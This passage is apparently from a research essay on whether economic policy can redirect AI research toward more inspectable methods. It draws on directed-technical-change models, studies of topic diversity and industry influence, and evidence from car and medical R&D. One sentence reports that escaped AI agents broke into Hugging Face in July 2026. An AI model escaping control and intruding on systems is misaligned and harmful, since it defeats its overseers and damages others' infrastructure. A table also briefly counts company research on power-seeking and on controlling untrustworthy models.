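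Even if a large enough tax can redirect research on its own, there is a reason to add a subsidy, because this economy has two separate failures. Polluters don't pay for the damage they do, which a tax can correct. Scientists also don't get paid for what others later build on their work, and this hurts the challenging technology more.

Dechezleprêtre and Hémous use gas plants and solar panels to explain why research flows to the technology that is already ahead. If the economy is going to move to clean energy, an improved gas plant delivers most of its benefits soon, while its inventor can still profit from them. An improved solar panel delivers many of its benefits decades later, through better panels that other people will invent and sell. So even a tax that exactly matches the damage from pollution leaves too little research on solar panels.

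Using the tax alone for both purposes is expensive. In one simulation by Acemoglu and colleagues, the initial tax has to be 40 times higher without a research subsidy than with one. Across their simulations, relying on the tax alone costs between 1% and 3.2% of consumption.

For AI, a rule or legal liability that made companies pay for the harm their systems cause would serve the same purpose as the tax. Without such a measure, research grants alone have to overcome the full advantage of the technology that is already ahead.

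### Small budgets do not drain the incumbent

The most questionable step in applying this model to AI is assuming a fixed number of scientists. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous warn that this assumption matters a great deal, because every scientist who joins the clean side leaves the dirty side. In the model, clean technology catches up partly because dirty technology stops improving.

If scientists are equally productive in both fields, the model implies that a challenger narrows the gap only when it has more than half of them. Public AI programmes do not move that many. Suppose a government moves 2% of AI researchers to a more inspectable method. With the other 98% still working on it, the incumbent improves about 49 times as fast, and the gap widens almost as quickly as before. Even Carchidi's proposal for neuro-symbolic AI comes to only $300 million a year, roughly the cost of developing a single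 leading system.

Two things could rescue a small programme. The first is that a neglected field may have easier discoveries left, so each researcher achieves more. This surely happens, but an advantage of 49 to 1 per researcher seems very unlikely.

The other is spillovers, knowledge that passes from one technology to its rival. The basic model has none, but real challengers borrow constantly. Donald (2023), in *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation*, points out that Tesla's first prototype was a petrol car whose engine engineers had replaced with batteries, and that the inventors of the modern solar cell used what semiconductor researchers already knew about silicon.

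Suppose scientists draw as much on the rival technology's knowledge as on their own, a variant that Dechezleprêtre and Hémous mention in a footnote. In the worked example, the exponent on the gap then falls from 1.33 to 0.33. A challenger at a quarter of the incumbent's level needs its returns multiplied by 1.6 instead of 6.3, and one at a tenth needs about 2.2 instead of 22. The challenger at a quarter of the incumbent's level can also keep pace with a fifth of the scientists instead of half.

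Donald estimated spillovers from the citations in American patents. In transport and electricity, they were strong enough to prevent lock-in, so moderate policies would eventually shift research. But in the model, with a carbon price of $51 a tonne and a 30% subsidy for clean innovation, the shift took 121 years in transport and 127 in electricity to get halfway to the new long-run position. When Donald removed the spillovers, the model wrongly predicted that dirty technologies would strengthen their position during the 2010s.

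AI methods differ widely in how much they can borrow from the incumbent. Software proofs can borrow a lot, since language models now write them. A paradigm with its own hardware and no use for trained networks would borrow very little, which puts it close to the basic model, where small budgets look hopeless. A funder with little money should therefore prefer challengers that improve when the incumbent does.

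Spillovers also run from the challenger to the incumbent. A tool that shows engineers why a model fails helps them build a stronger model, so some of the public money spent on the challenger improves the incumbent. This makes it harder for the challenger to catch up, but it is not a reason to give up on the tool.

### Is safety a rival to capability or a complement?

The model implies very different policies for substitutes and complements, and safe AI can be either. An opaque system and a provable one are substitutes for a grid operator who will buy only one of them. Tools for inspecting existing AI models are complements, because they add to a product that people already want instead of replacing it.

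On this view, capability and assurance are complements. A hospital gets little use out of a capable diagnostic system that it can't rely on. The further reliability falls behind, the more a company can earn by improving it, so research goes there without a subsidy. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous similarly conclude that once a carbon price is in place, companies develop energy-saving technology largely because it saves their customers money, so research subsidies matter much less. AI companies have their own interpretability teams, which is what one would expect if this were at least partly true of AI.

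But the argument covers only harm that customers notice and will pay to avoid. The hospital will pay for fewer wrong diagnoses. It has much less reason to pay to reduce the risk that someone else will use the same model to attack a power grid, because most of the benefit goes to strangers.

Acemoglu and colleagues discuss a variant of their model that fits this kind of safety better. It has no separate clean technology, and scientists can make existing machines either more productive or less polluting. Reducing pollution earns nothing, so nobody does it without support. Subsidies work, but they have to be permanent and they slow growth, because the old technology remains in use and keeps expanding. By this logic, public funding for inspection tools is easy to start but would have to continue indefinitely. A rival paradigm would cost far more at first but might eventually need no public funding.

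Making the leading technology cleaner can also strengthen its lead. Cheap shale gas replaced coal in many American power stations and cut emissions at first, but it also made fossil-fuel research more profitable. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous cite a study that found green patents fell substantially relative to fossil-fuel patents from 2011, and that predicts emissions will end up higher as a result. Better inspection tools could entrench opaque AI in the same way, though wider use of opaque AI would do little harm if the tools were good enough to reveal the dangerous failures.

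### Why researchers neglect technologies that everyone may need later

Scientists in the basic model think only one period ahead. *Diversity and Technological Progress* (Acemoglu, 2012) shows why even far-sighted researchers often won't work on an alternative before the world needs it.

A scientist might divide her time between a technology in use today and one that nobody uses yet. The second has probability p of replacing the first in the next period. There is also a probability v that somebody else will have improved on her invention by then, in which case she will earn nothing more from it. A success with today's technology pays 1 immediately and, on average, (1 − p)(1 − v) later, while a success with the alternative pays only p(1 − v) on average, all of it later.

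If p and v are both one half, the two values are 1.25 and 0.25, so success with today's technology pays five times as much as success with the alternative. If v rises to 0.9, it pays 21 times as much. Society benefits from later improvements no matter who sells them. If each improvement adds 10% to quality, success with today's technology is worth about three times as much to society as success with the alternative, and this ratio hardly changes as v rises.

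Faster progress therefore makes private researchers neglect alternatives more, though the alternatives are no less useful to society. This part of the theory probably fits AI best. A company that improves a method nobody will need until 2030 can expect others to surpass its work long before then. The argument requires a fair chance that the world will switch to an alternative. If large neural networks will always be the best choice, p is close to zero and neglecting the alternatives is sensible.

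Acemoglu sees a partial remedy in researchers who disagree with the majority or enjoy unfashionable problems, because they will work on alternatives for less reward. A government could support them cheaply without knowing which alternative will succeed.

Researchers can crowd into one problem and neglect another even when they collect the full value of their discoveries. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) starts with two researchers and two problems. To put numbers on the example, suppose the solutions are worth $150 million and $100 million. One researcher working alone on a problem has a 50% chance of solving it, and two have a 75% chance between them. If both take the more valuable problem, each can expect half of 75% of $150 million, or about $56 million. Either would expect only $50 million from switching, so both stay. But their expected total is $112.5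 million, compared with $125 million if they split up.

Each researcher ignores how joining a popular problem lowers everyone else's chance of solving it first. Patents don't correct this, because they reward solutions and nobody owns an unsolved problem. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest subsidising less profitable lines of research, possibly with a levy on patent profits.

Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, complicate this advice. In their model, firms race for easy but less valuable discoveries, and also take on difficult ones when they can keep more of the value. Correcting this requires a policy that accounts for inventions researchers could have made but didn't, which patents and prizes usually can't do. According to an earlier version of the abstract, printed by Marginal Revolution (2017), patents and prizes can even leave society worse off than no policy.

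The two models also differ on whether research should be concentrated. Bryan and Lemus assume that researchers can switch projects freely and never duplicate each other's work, so the best plan is to put everyone on the most valuable project, then the next. Hopenhayn and Squintani assume that switching is costly and duplication common, so crowding is wasteful. AI seems closer to their assumptions because several companies train very similar models at enormous cost, although people move easily between projects that use the same chips and skills. The concentration of researchers on one paradigm doesn't prove that something has gone wrong. A funder also has to judge what the missing research would have been worth, and for most inspectable methods nobody has those estimates.

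### Lock-in through use, and the quarrel over keyboards

Technologies can pull ahead because people use them, as well as because scientists improve them. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may choose either side of the road. At first they choose more or less at random. Once one side has a clear lead, everyone has a good reason to join it, and a small payment to individual drivers won't change their minds. Chance decides which side wins, and it need not be the better one.

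Puffert's *Path Dependence* reproduces a later numerical example of Arthur's. Technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten people who adopt it. Technology B is worth 4 at first but gains 3 for every ten. Each newcomer chooses A because it is worth more at the time. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 with as many adoptions.

With the same numbers, a government that acts at the start would pay the first 20 users of B the difference, spending about 60 in total, and after that B would attract users without a subsidy. If it waits until 90 people have adopted A, it would have to pay about 50 users and spend about 375. A subsidy of 5 per user would achieve nothing at either date, because the first user of B would need 6 at the start and 15 later.

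The best-known supposed example is the QWERTY keyboard. According to the economic historian Paul David, its designers were partly trying to stop the keys of an early typewriter from jamming. Typing schools happened to teach fast eight-finger typing on QWERTY first, so offices bought QWERTY machines because the available typists knew that layout, and new typists learned it because offices used it. The Dvorak keyboard of the 1930s never became widely used, although experiments seemed to show that it was much better.

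Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, re-examined those experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. Puffert reports that the tests favouring Dvorak were dubious and that the ergonomic studies Liebowitz and Margolis cite put its advantage at no more than 2% to 6%, too little to justify retraining anyone. They did not answer David's explanation of how QWERTY won, so the keyboard may well owe its dominance to history, but it is not a bad design.

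Liebowitz and Margolis's wider objection, published in 1995, is more of a problem for advocates of public funding. If B will be worth more than A, they argued, somebody can buy the rights to B, sell it below cost to the first users and profit later. An inferior technology should therefore survive only when people could not have known better, or when switching would cost more than it gained. They doubted that anyone had documented a case outside those exceptions.

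Puffert replies that people choose a technology when it is new, and at that point they usually can't know better. His example is the railway gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches. George Stephenson took it from horse-drawn coal wagons near Newcastle, and more than half of the world's railways now use it, though most engineers have favoured something wider. This is not a market failure by Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, because rebuilding the railways would cost too much, but a little more thought in the 1820s might have led to a better gauge.

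AI companies have far more foresight and money than early typewriter makers. If a more inspectable method promised to beat large neural networks commercially, one of these companies could pay for its development and keep the profits. They have mostly not done so, which is some evidence against the idea that a better product needs only a little public funding to succeed. The case for public money is stronger where the main benefit of an inspectable method goes to people who are not its customers. Even a far-sighted company could not earn profits from that benefit to cover its early losses. The same argument supports public funding for clean energy, and it holds even if neural networks are the best choice for everyone who buys them.

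## Has industry money narrowed AI research, and was safety among the losses?

If researchers neglect alternatives as much as the theory predicts, their publications should show it. Several teams have checked by sorting AI papers into topics and comparing those that companies write or fund with the rest. Research has clearly concentrated on large neural networks, and company papers cover a somewhat narrower range of topics than other papers. It is much less clear whether company money caused the concentration. Companies do a lot of safety research, but nearly all of it concerns the kind of system they already sell.

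### How widely AI research spreads

The most thorough study is by Klinger and colleagues. They downloaded 1.84 million papers posted by August 2020 on arXiv, a free website where researchers in physics, mathematics and computing share their work, often before peer review. Four of the site's subject categories are plainly about AI, and together they held just under 89,000 papers. To find AI papers filed elsewhere, the team listed words unusually common in those four categories, added words that appear in similar contexts, and picked out papers in other categories that used many of them.

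A program then grouped words that tend to occur in the same abstracts, which produced 750 topics. The team dropped 193 of these, mostly stock academic phrases, and treated each paper as a mixture of the rest. One topic covered patients and healthcare, another recurrent neural networks, and another theorems and automated reasoning. Three measures of thematic diversity, meaning how widely and evenly research spreads over topics, came out of this:

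- Balance is how evenly the papers spread over the topics.
- Weitzman diversity adds up how different the topics are from one another, however many papers each has. Two topics count as very different if they rarely occur in the same paper.
- Rao-Stirling diversity combines both ideas. For each pair of topics, it multiplies their two shares of the research by the distance between them, and then adds up the results.

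In a hypothetical field with three topics (language models, theorem proving and swarm algorithms), all at a distance of 1 from each other, the Rao-Stirling score is 0.67 if each topic has a third of the papers. If language models take 90% and the others 5% each, the score falls to about 0.19. The Weitzman score stays the same, because all three topics still exist. It therefore comes closest to measuring whether anyone still works on the alternatives, while the other two measures show how much of the field does.

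On two measures of diversity, balance and Rao-Stirling, AI research became much more diverse after 2012, as neural networks spread to new uses, and then stopped diversifying around 2017. A third, the Weitzman measure, rose earlier and levelled off more smoothly. The team found broadly the same pattern when they chose AI papers by citations instead of words, used a different program to find topics, or drew the same number of papers from every year. In some of these tests, diversity fell slightly at the end of the period.

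The "narrowing" in the study's title is mostly a stall in diversity after a long rise. By these measures, AI research was more varied in 2020 than in 2012, but its composition had changed. The share devoted to computer vision and language grew, while the share devoted to a group of topics centred on symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and logic, shrank. That group includes automated theorem proving, which formal verification depends on.

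### Are companies really narrower?

Companies made up about 10% of the institutional contributions to AI papers, ten times their share in the rest of arXiv. Klinger and colleagues drew 1,000 papers from after 2015 that involved a company and 1,000 that did not, compared their diversity, and repeated this 30 times. The company papers were less diverse on all three measures, each calculated in three ways.

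This is the study's firmest result, but it doesn't show that a typical company's research is narrower than a typical university's. Company papers come largely from a few big laboratories, while the others come from hundreds of universities around the world. A thousand papers from 15 laboratories could easily cover a narrower range of research than a thousand papers from 500 universities, even if each laboratory's work were as broad as any university's.

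To get around this, the team compared individual organisations. They gave each of the 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers a diversity score for 2018, 2019 and 2020. They then used a statistical method called regression to compare companies with other organisations that publish about as much. They ran it on all nine measures, once with and once without a separate baseline for every organisation (a fixed effect), which gave 18 estimates of how companies differ.

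Fifteen of the 18 estimates are negative, which fits the idea that companies do narrower research. But only five have a t-value above 2 in size. A t-value is an estimate divided by its standard error (roughly, how much the estimate would vary by chance), and researchers usually want a value of about 2 before they treat a difference as more than noise. All five come from one of the three ways of calculating each measure, so the finding depends on a technical choice. The printed results are misleading because they put stars for statistical significance next to estimates that aren't significant, including one with a t-value of −0.15.

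The nine estimates with fixed effects have a deeper problem. Each organisation's baseline already absorbs everything about it that stays the same from 2018 to 2020, including whether it is a company. If Google scores two points below average, the data cannot show whether it loses one point for being a company and one for being Google, or both for being Google. Software can still produce a number by adding a rule for splitting the two points, but the number then depends on that rule. Klinger and colleagues note that the company effect gets stronger in these versions and take this as a sign that companies differ from one another. It is safer to set these versions aside. Of the nine remaining estimates, two are clearly different from zero, and both are negative.

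The fixed effects are more useful for comparing one university with another. MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford were among the narrowest organisations in the data, narrower than many smaller universities in other countries. The margins of error are wide, and the team advises caution, but these four are also among the universities that write the most papers with companies. Companies may have drawn them toward their own interests, or the best-known researchers everywhere may have pursued the same promising method.

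Company papers also receive about twice as many citations as others, even after Klinger and colleagues adjusted for topic and year. That gives companies an outsized audience, but a citation often means only that someone used a company's software or data. Klinger and colleagues call their analysis descriptive. To find out whether companies shape other people's research, they suggest checking whether scientists change topics after moving from a university to a company or starting to work with one.

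### What has changed since ChatGPT

That study's data end more than two years before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted 80,814 papers at five leading AI conferences from 2017 to 2025. Until 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model". In 2025, 3,720 did, or almost one in five. Machine translation, once a defining subject at the main conference on language, has barely grown since 2022.

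The five conferences accepted more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so a topic could lose half its share without losing any researchers. The number of people working on an alternative approach probably matters more to its survival than their share of the field. A group of 200 active specialists can train successors and pass on its methods whether AI as a whole has 5,000 researchers or 500,000.

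In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much the words and technical terms differed between pairs of papers published in the same year within a discipline. Computer science papers grew more alike at an almost constant rate from 2015 to 2025, though slightly more slowly after 2021. In physics and mathematics, the similarity between papers changed little.

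This result and the rise in diversity up to 2017 can both be right, because Bekkerman and colleagues studied all of computer science, not only AI. When specialists in databases or computer graphics take up neural networks, AI research becomes more varied, because it now includes their subjects, while computer science becomes more uniform. Uniformity across the whole discipline is more worrying than uniformity within AI for anyone who wants alternatives, because those specialists used to work with other methods.

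But some of the decline may come from formatting. Biomedical papers also seemed to be growing more alike, but most of that trend disappeared when the team removed standard phrases about licensing and authors' roles. They did not do the same for computer science, where the share of papers following a common five-section layout rose from 25% to 55%. They attribute the trend there to deep learning and generative AI, based on the most common technical terms.

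Companies do not seem to have increased their share of AI papers between 2021 and 2025. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, collected papers from arXiv's main AI category, which grew from about 12,500 in 2021 to 44,800 in 2025. Among the papers whose authors' institutions they could identify, companies took part in 38% in 2021 and 35% in 2025. They could not identify the institutions for about a third of the papers, so the small drop may not be real. If companies did cause the recent concentration, they must have done it mainly by influencing what academics work on, rather than by writing a larger share of the papers.

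### Jobs, grants and chips

Companies can influence the field by hiring researchers, paying for research at universities, or controlling resources that all researchers need. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), a review of how norms in AI research are changing, treats the loss of academics to industry, unequal access to computing, and private data as separate problems. Their remedies also differ. A government worried about hiring could raise academic salaries, while one worried about access to computing could buy chips.

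AI hiring has shifted toward industry. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson tracked the change in a 2023 *Science* article, and Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* repeats their main figures. In 2004, 21% of new AI PhDs went to industry. By 2020 it was nearly 70%, compared with 30% to 40% in the life sciences. Companies were also hiring eight times as many AI professors away from American universities as in 2006. These figures show who employs AI researchers, but not what they would have studied if they had stayed in academia. Many would surely have worked on neural networks anyway.

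Companies fund a smaller share of AI papers than one might expect. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) examined the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten top conferences between 2018 and 2022. Companies had funded about 10% of them, and public or non-profit bodies 51%. The company share peaked at 11% in 2020 and was 9% in 2022. These are minimum figures, because some authors don't mention their funders and free computing or data may not count as funding.

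Company-funded papers drew on a slightly narrower range of work. The ten fields they cited most received 77% of their citations, compared with 75% for papers with public or non-profit funding and 72% for papers with no funding. By this measure, publicly funded papers were closer to company-funded papers than to unfunded ones. If public grants as they now work did much to protect unusual research, publicly funded papers should look more like the unfunded ones. Perhaps people who win grants of any kind tend to work on popular subjects.

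The gap in computing is much larger. According to Brookings, industry's models for a standard image-recognition test in 2021 were on average 29 times the size of academic ones. Industry built 96% of the largest AI models that year, up from 11% in 2010. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024 and that Epoch AI could not identify any from academia. In a 2024 survey, a typical academic could use about four graphics chips (GPUs) at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting computing power.

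Academics short of chips have not moved on any large scale to methods that don't need many. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind systems such as ChatGPT, rose from 2% of accepted papers at eight conferences in 2022 to 35% in 2024. About three quarters of these papers had a senior author at a university, and the median paper used four GPUs.

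Academics manage this by starting from models that others have trained. Only 13% of the papers dealt with pre-training, the stage that needs the most chips, and the most commonly used models were from Llama, which Meta lets anyone download. A doctoral student with four GPUs can examine or adapt a Llama model in a few months. No company offers her a large, well-tested neuro-symbolic system, so she would have to build most of one herself. Free models may therefore draw more academics into the leading paradigm than company salaries or grants do. They also make interpretability research possible at universities, which helps academics inspect existing systems, but they make it harder for a different kind of system to attract researchers.

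Among the papers that Hao and colleagues studied, those that used more computing power tended to get more citations, although *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) argues in its title that language researchers should not count on this. An academic who wants to be cited will probably use extra public computing for larger experiments on the same models. Brookings recommends public computing, better support for academics and easier immigration for AI researchers. These would all strengthen universities, but they would broaden research only if universities used that strength to do something different from industry. The narrow range of work at the richest universities suggests they might not.

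None of these studies can rule out the simpler explanation that researchers turned to neural networks because they worked far better than anything else. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that some diversity is a bad sign, for example when academics stick to old techniques because they lack the skills or equipment for better ones. To separate the effect of company money from that of neural networks' success, someone would have to find researchers who gained or lost company support for reasons unrelated to their subject, and see what they studied next.

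### The safety research that companies do, and the kind they leave

By 2020, companies specialised in at least one safety topic. Klinger and colleagues found that they were more active than academia in research on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a network, such as a stop sign with a few stickers on it. Academics did relatively more on law and ethics, and on medicine. A company that sells image recognition has a commercial reason to study adversarial examples, because it loses customers if stickers can defeat its product.

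*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five leading AI companies with six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. Its counts imply that about 15% of the companies' papers on generative AI dealt with safety or reliability, against 12% of the universities'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the six universities. On these figures, industry has not driven safety out of AI research.

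The companies concentrated on alignment, which here means training a model to behave as its developers intend, and on testing before release. They left research on ethics and bias almost entirely to academics. Only 4% of their papers dealt with problems that arise once people use the products, such as persuasion, misinformation, or mistakes in medicine and finance. The share at universities was only slightly higher, at 6%. Strauss and colleagues attribute this partly to limited access to data, because only the companies can see how their customers use the models. The share of the wider literature devoted to bias has also fallen since mid-2023, according to *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of research on the limitations of language models.

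Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) give a more detailed breakdown in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They found 80 papers published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind from January 2022 to July 2024 on how to develop AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale harm, and assigned each to one category.

| Type of research | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | 39% |
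| Interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 | 11% |
| Tendencies to seek power | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design, such as systems with formal proofs | 2 | 3% |
| Making models forget dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% |
| Deliberately flawed models for testing safety methods | 1 | 1% |
| Safety when several AI systems interact | 0 | 0% |
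| Controlling models that may be working against their developer | 0 | 0% |

Delaney and colleagues also asked what a company would gain from each type of safety research. The work can improve the company's reputation, help it comply with regulations, or make its products more useful. Human feedback is especially good for making products more useful. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, and it turned out to make chatbots much better at answering questions. Interpretability could help a company comply with rules that require explanations for automated decisions.

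They concluded that three types of research had few or no papers and were unlikely to become much more attractive to companies: safety by design, deliberately flawed models, and interactions between AI systems. These types would probably progress slowly without money from governments, charities or universities. Research on controlling untrustworthy models also had no papers, but they didn't include it in this list.

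The map covers only published papers from three companies, and some kinds of research are easier to publish than others. A paper on how to break a model's defences might help attackers, while one explaining how a network recognises a quotation mark would not. The table may therefore overstate how much of the companies' research is on interpretability and understate how much is on robustness.

The forecast has already proved wrong in one case, that of deliberately flawed models. Anthropic, for example, now makes them quite readily because it needs them to test its own tools. A government that had funded several years of this work in 2024 might now be duplicating what companies do anyway. Companies could also take up research on interactions between AI systems, which they have had a much stronger reason to study since escaped agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

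Safety by design looks more like a lasting gap, and it is the category closest to the alternatives public funders have in mind. OpenAI's sparse networks are perhaps the nearest example from a leading company since 2024, but a company gains little from such an expensive design while its customers are content with current systems.

Defenders of industry have a good answer to anyone who says that its money has ended research on inspectable AI, because companies now lead that research. Almost a quarter of the papers on the map concern interpretability, and OpenAI and Anthropic produced both the sparse networks and the translation of activations into words. Universities could hardly have translated the activations of a leading commercial model without a company's permission.

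This research is a weaker answer to the complaint about the direction of AI research, because it complements the networks companies already build. Delaney and colleagues suggest that universities may be well suited to interpretability, since much of it does not need the largest models and it leads naturally to papers. With public money, universities could take on the long-range work that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have cut back.

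### Three hurdles for a funder who wants more variety

Klinger and colleagues list several measures a government might try, including computing for academics, new benchmarks that reward what other methods do well, and long-term funding for methods that are currently behind. They also see three hurdles that all these measures would face.

Officials face much the same incentive problem as researchers. A minister who backs the leading technology can expect new companies and jobs before the next election, while the benefits of an alternative may arrive decades later or in another country. Current spending fits this pattern. Among the foundation-model papers whose funders Hao and colleagues could classify, 85% acknowledged government money and 29% company money. The 85% is probably too high for the field as a whole, because only about 15% of the papers named a funder and public grants usually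 require an acknowledgement. Even so, governments are clearly funding a good deal of research on the method that is already ahead.

Officials also know much less than applicants about how good a project is and whether it is really different. If a government announces money for safety by design, a laboratory can describe its ordinary work on robustness in those terms. Outside experts can help less than usual, because unfashionable fields have few of them and most reviewers come from the mainstream. Delaney and colleagues warn that their map of neglected topics cannot identify good funding opportunities on its own, because it leaves out how promising each line of research is. A topic may have no papers because companies cannot profit from it, or because the approach doesn't work.

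The last obstacle is that most public research budgets are small next to what the largest technology companies spend, so Klinger and colleagues doubt that targeted grants alone would change AI's direction much. They think grants would need support from measures that make companies want the alternatives, such as penalties for harmful errors or for heavy use of energy or personal data.

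## Has public money redirected other technologies?

Governments have long tried to steer other technologies with research grants and with measures that change what companies can earn, such as fuel taxes. Good evidence on the results is rare. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous cite a review of 1,700 papers on direct public funding for innovation, only 42 of which used rigorous statistical methods. The main difficulty is that officials prefer to fund fields that already look promising, so a field may do well after a grant programme whether or not the grants helped. The best studies compare firms or researchers that faced different prices, or received different amounts of money, for reasons unrelated to their prospects.

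### What expensive fuel did to car research

The closest test of the coal-and-solar model comes from the car industry. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) covers 6,419 "clean" patents, on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, and 18,652 "dirty" ones, on combustion engines. It counts only inventions patented in all three of the United States, Europe and Japan, which leaves out most of the trivial ones. The patents' holders, about 3,400 companies and individual inventors, filed one clean patent for every ten dirty ones in the 1980s and six for every ten by 2005.

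The study uses the fact that fuel prices move differently across countries, mostly because of taxes. General Motors sells a larger share of its cars in America than Toyota does, so a higher American fuel tax gives General Motors a stronger reason to change its research. The team estimated each firm's exposure to each country's prices from where it filed patents between 1965 and 1985. If a firm filed 20 patents in the United States and 10 in Germany, American price changes counted for two thirds and German ones for a third, before an adjustment for the size of each economy. The team then examined how patenting from 1986 to 2005 responded to each firm's weighted average fuel price, its past patents, and the patents of other firms in the countries where its inventors worked.

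| A 10% increase in | Change in clean patents | Change in engine patents |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel price, including tax | +10% | −6% |
| The firm's own past clean patents | +3.1% | None detectable |
| The firm's own past engine patents | +1.4% | +5.6% |
| Other firms' clean patents in the same countries | +2.7% | −0.9% |
| Other firms' engine patents in the same countries | −1.7% | +1.5% |

The lower four rows show path dependence. A company's long record with combustion engines slightly raised its number of electric car patents, but raised its number of new engine patents four times as much. Inventors surrounded by engine research also produced fewer clean patents than those surrounded by clean research.

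Expensive electricity went with fewer clean patents, as one would expect if companies were thinking about the running costs of electric cars, though this estimate is less precise. The result is partial evidence against the possibility that environmental concern explains both high fuel taxes and the research, because an environmentally minded government would probably let both fuel and electricity become more expensive.

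The fall in engine patents is better supported than the rise in clean ones. Aghion and colleagues repeated the analysis with two older statistical methods. One showed a smaller but still clear increase in clean patents, and the other showed no clear increase, although they argue that the latter relies on an assumption their data violate. When they started the analysis in 1991 instead of 1986, they still detected an increase only with their preferred method. Engine patents fell in all these versions, though not always by a statistically significant amount.

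The study is mainly about prices, and its results on research money are less encouraging. Aghion and colleagues included each country's public spending on research into energy-efficient transport and found that it had no significant effect on clean patents. In their main analysis, the margin of error rules out a rise of more than 3% from a doubling of that spending. The same spending did affect "grey" patents, which cover technologies that make combustion engines use less fuel. Doubling the spending went with about 6% more grey patents.

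The paper's explanation is that most of the money was for energy efficiency in the first place, so governments got the improvements to existing technology that they had paid for. An AI programme with a broad title such as "trustworthy AI" could easily end up improving existing methods too, since most of the people qualified to apply work on large neural networks. Still, the finding isn't strong evidence that research grants fail. The data cover national spending and do not show which firms received any of it, and government-funded university research may take a decade to appear in a car maker's patents.

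The team used their estimates to simulate, from 2005 onward, how large a tax would be needed for the accumulated stock of clean patents to overtake the dirty stock. With fuel prices unchanged, this happens only well after 2030. A permanent worldwide fuel price increase of 10% brings the date forward, but not to before 2030. An increase of 40% brings it to 2020. If the tax also slowed economic growth by a quarter of a percentage point a year, the date would be only two years later.

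In one version of the simulation, Aghion and colleagues removed path dependence by holding the accumulated knowledge of every firm and its neighbours at the 2005 level. The gap between the technologies then grew more slowly without a tax, but the 40% increase also achieved much less. Past work holds back the technology that is behind until a policy increases work on it, and then begins to help it. Aghion and colleagues describe the simulation as a rough exploration, and its dates depend on the less secure estimate for clean patents.

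Other studies of environmental policy also suggest that prices and rules can redirect innovation. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, who both worked on the car study, describe research on the European Union's carbon market, which covers only industrial plants above a certain size. Companies with plants large enough to be covered produced about 30% more low-carbon patents than similar companies whose plants were too small. After the Montreal Protocol began restricting ozone-depleting gases in 1989, patents on substitutes rose by 400% relative to patents on similar chemicals.

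Which new technologies a policy helps depends on how close they are to market. In a comparison of rich countries that Dechezleprêtre and Hémous also cite, general requirements to use renewable energy mostly encouraged patents on wind power, which was already close to competing with fossil fuels. Solar power was further behind and needed its own subsidies. By analogy, a general rule that AI systems must be inspectable would probably lead to better tools for examining today's networks long before it led to a new architecture.

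### Do companies build on public research or leave it to the state?

The strongest evidence on grants comes from medicine, where the US government's National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest funder of research. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) examines whether this money leads drug and biotechnology companies to invent more, or pays for work they would have done anyway.

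The study used a quirk in the way NIH awards grants. About 180 committees of scientists, each covering a scientific field, score the applications. The agency's institutes, most of which cover a disease or part of the body, then fund applications in order of rank until their budgets run out. Applications just above and just below the cut-off are of almost equal quality. In a given year, one area, such as research on cell signalling in cancer, may happen to have most of its borderline applications just above the cut-off, while another has most of its own just below. The first area then gets extra money for reasons that have little to do with its promise.

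Azoulay and colleagues traced these windfalls to company patents by identifying patents that cited NIH-funded papers. They also counted patents on closely related subjects that did not cite such papers. If public money had merely displaced private work, an increase in patents citing NIH-funded papers would have come with a decrease in the related patents. An extra $10 million for a research area led to a net increase of 2.7 private patents, or about one for every two or three grants.

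Crowding out was therefore not the main effect. However, half of the resulting patents were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for. This is a problem for a government that wants to cure a particular disease, but it may not be for an AI funder, depending on where the knowledge goes. If a grant for verifying power-grid software ends up improving aircraft software, the favoured method has still advanced, but if it mainly helps companies train larger opaque models, the grant has strengthened the method that already dominates.

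Drug companies also have unusually good reasons to build on public science. They rely on basic biology that no single firm could profitably fund, and patents let them keep the profits from the resulting drugs. AI companies would have a similar reason to use public research on inspectability only where it helped them sell something.

Grants to companies seem to work best when the companies are short of cash. Sabrina Howell compared small businesses whose applications for US Department of Energy grants scored just above the cut-off with those that scored just below it. As Dechezleprêtre and Hémous summarise her study, winners patented more, survived longer and were more likely to raise venture capital afterwards. The effect appeared in clean fields such as hydropower and efficient lighting but was too small to measure in natural gas and coal, probably because those firms could find money elsewhere.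 This is a reason to give AI grants to universities and small verification firms rather than to companies that already spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single model.

### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

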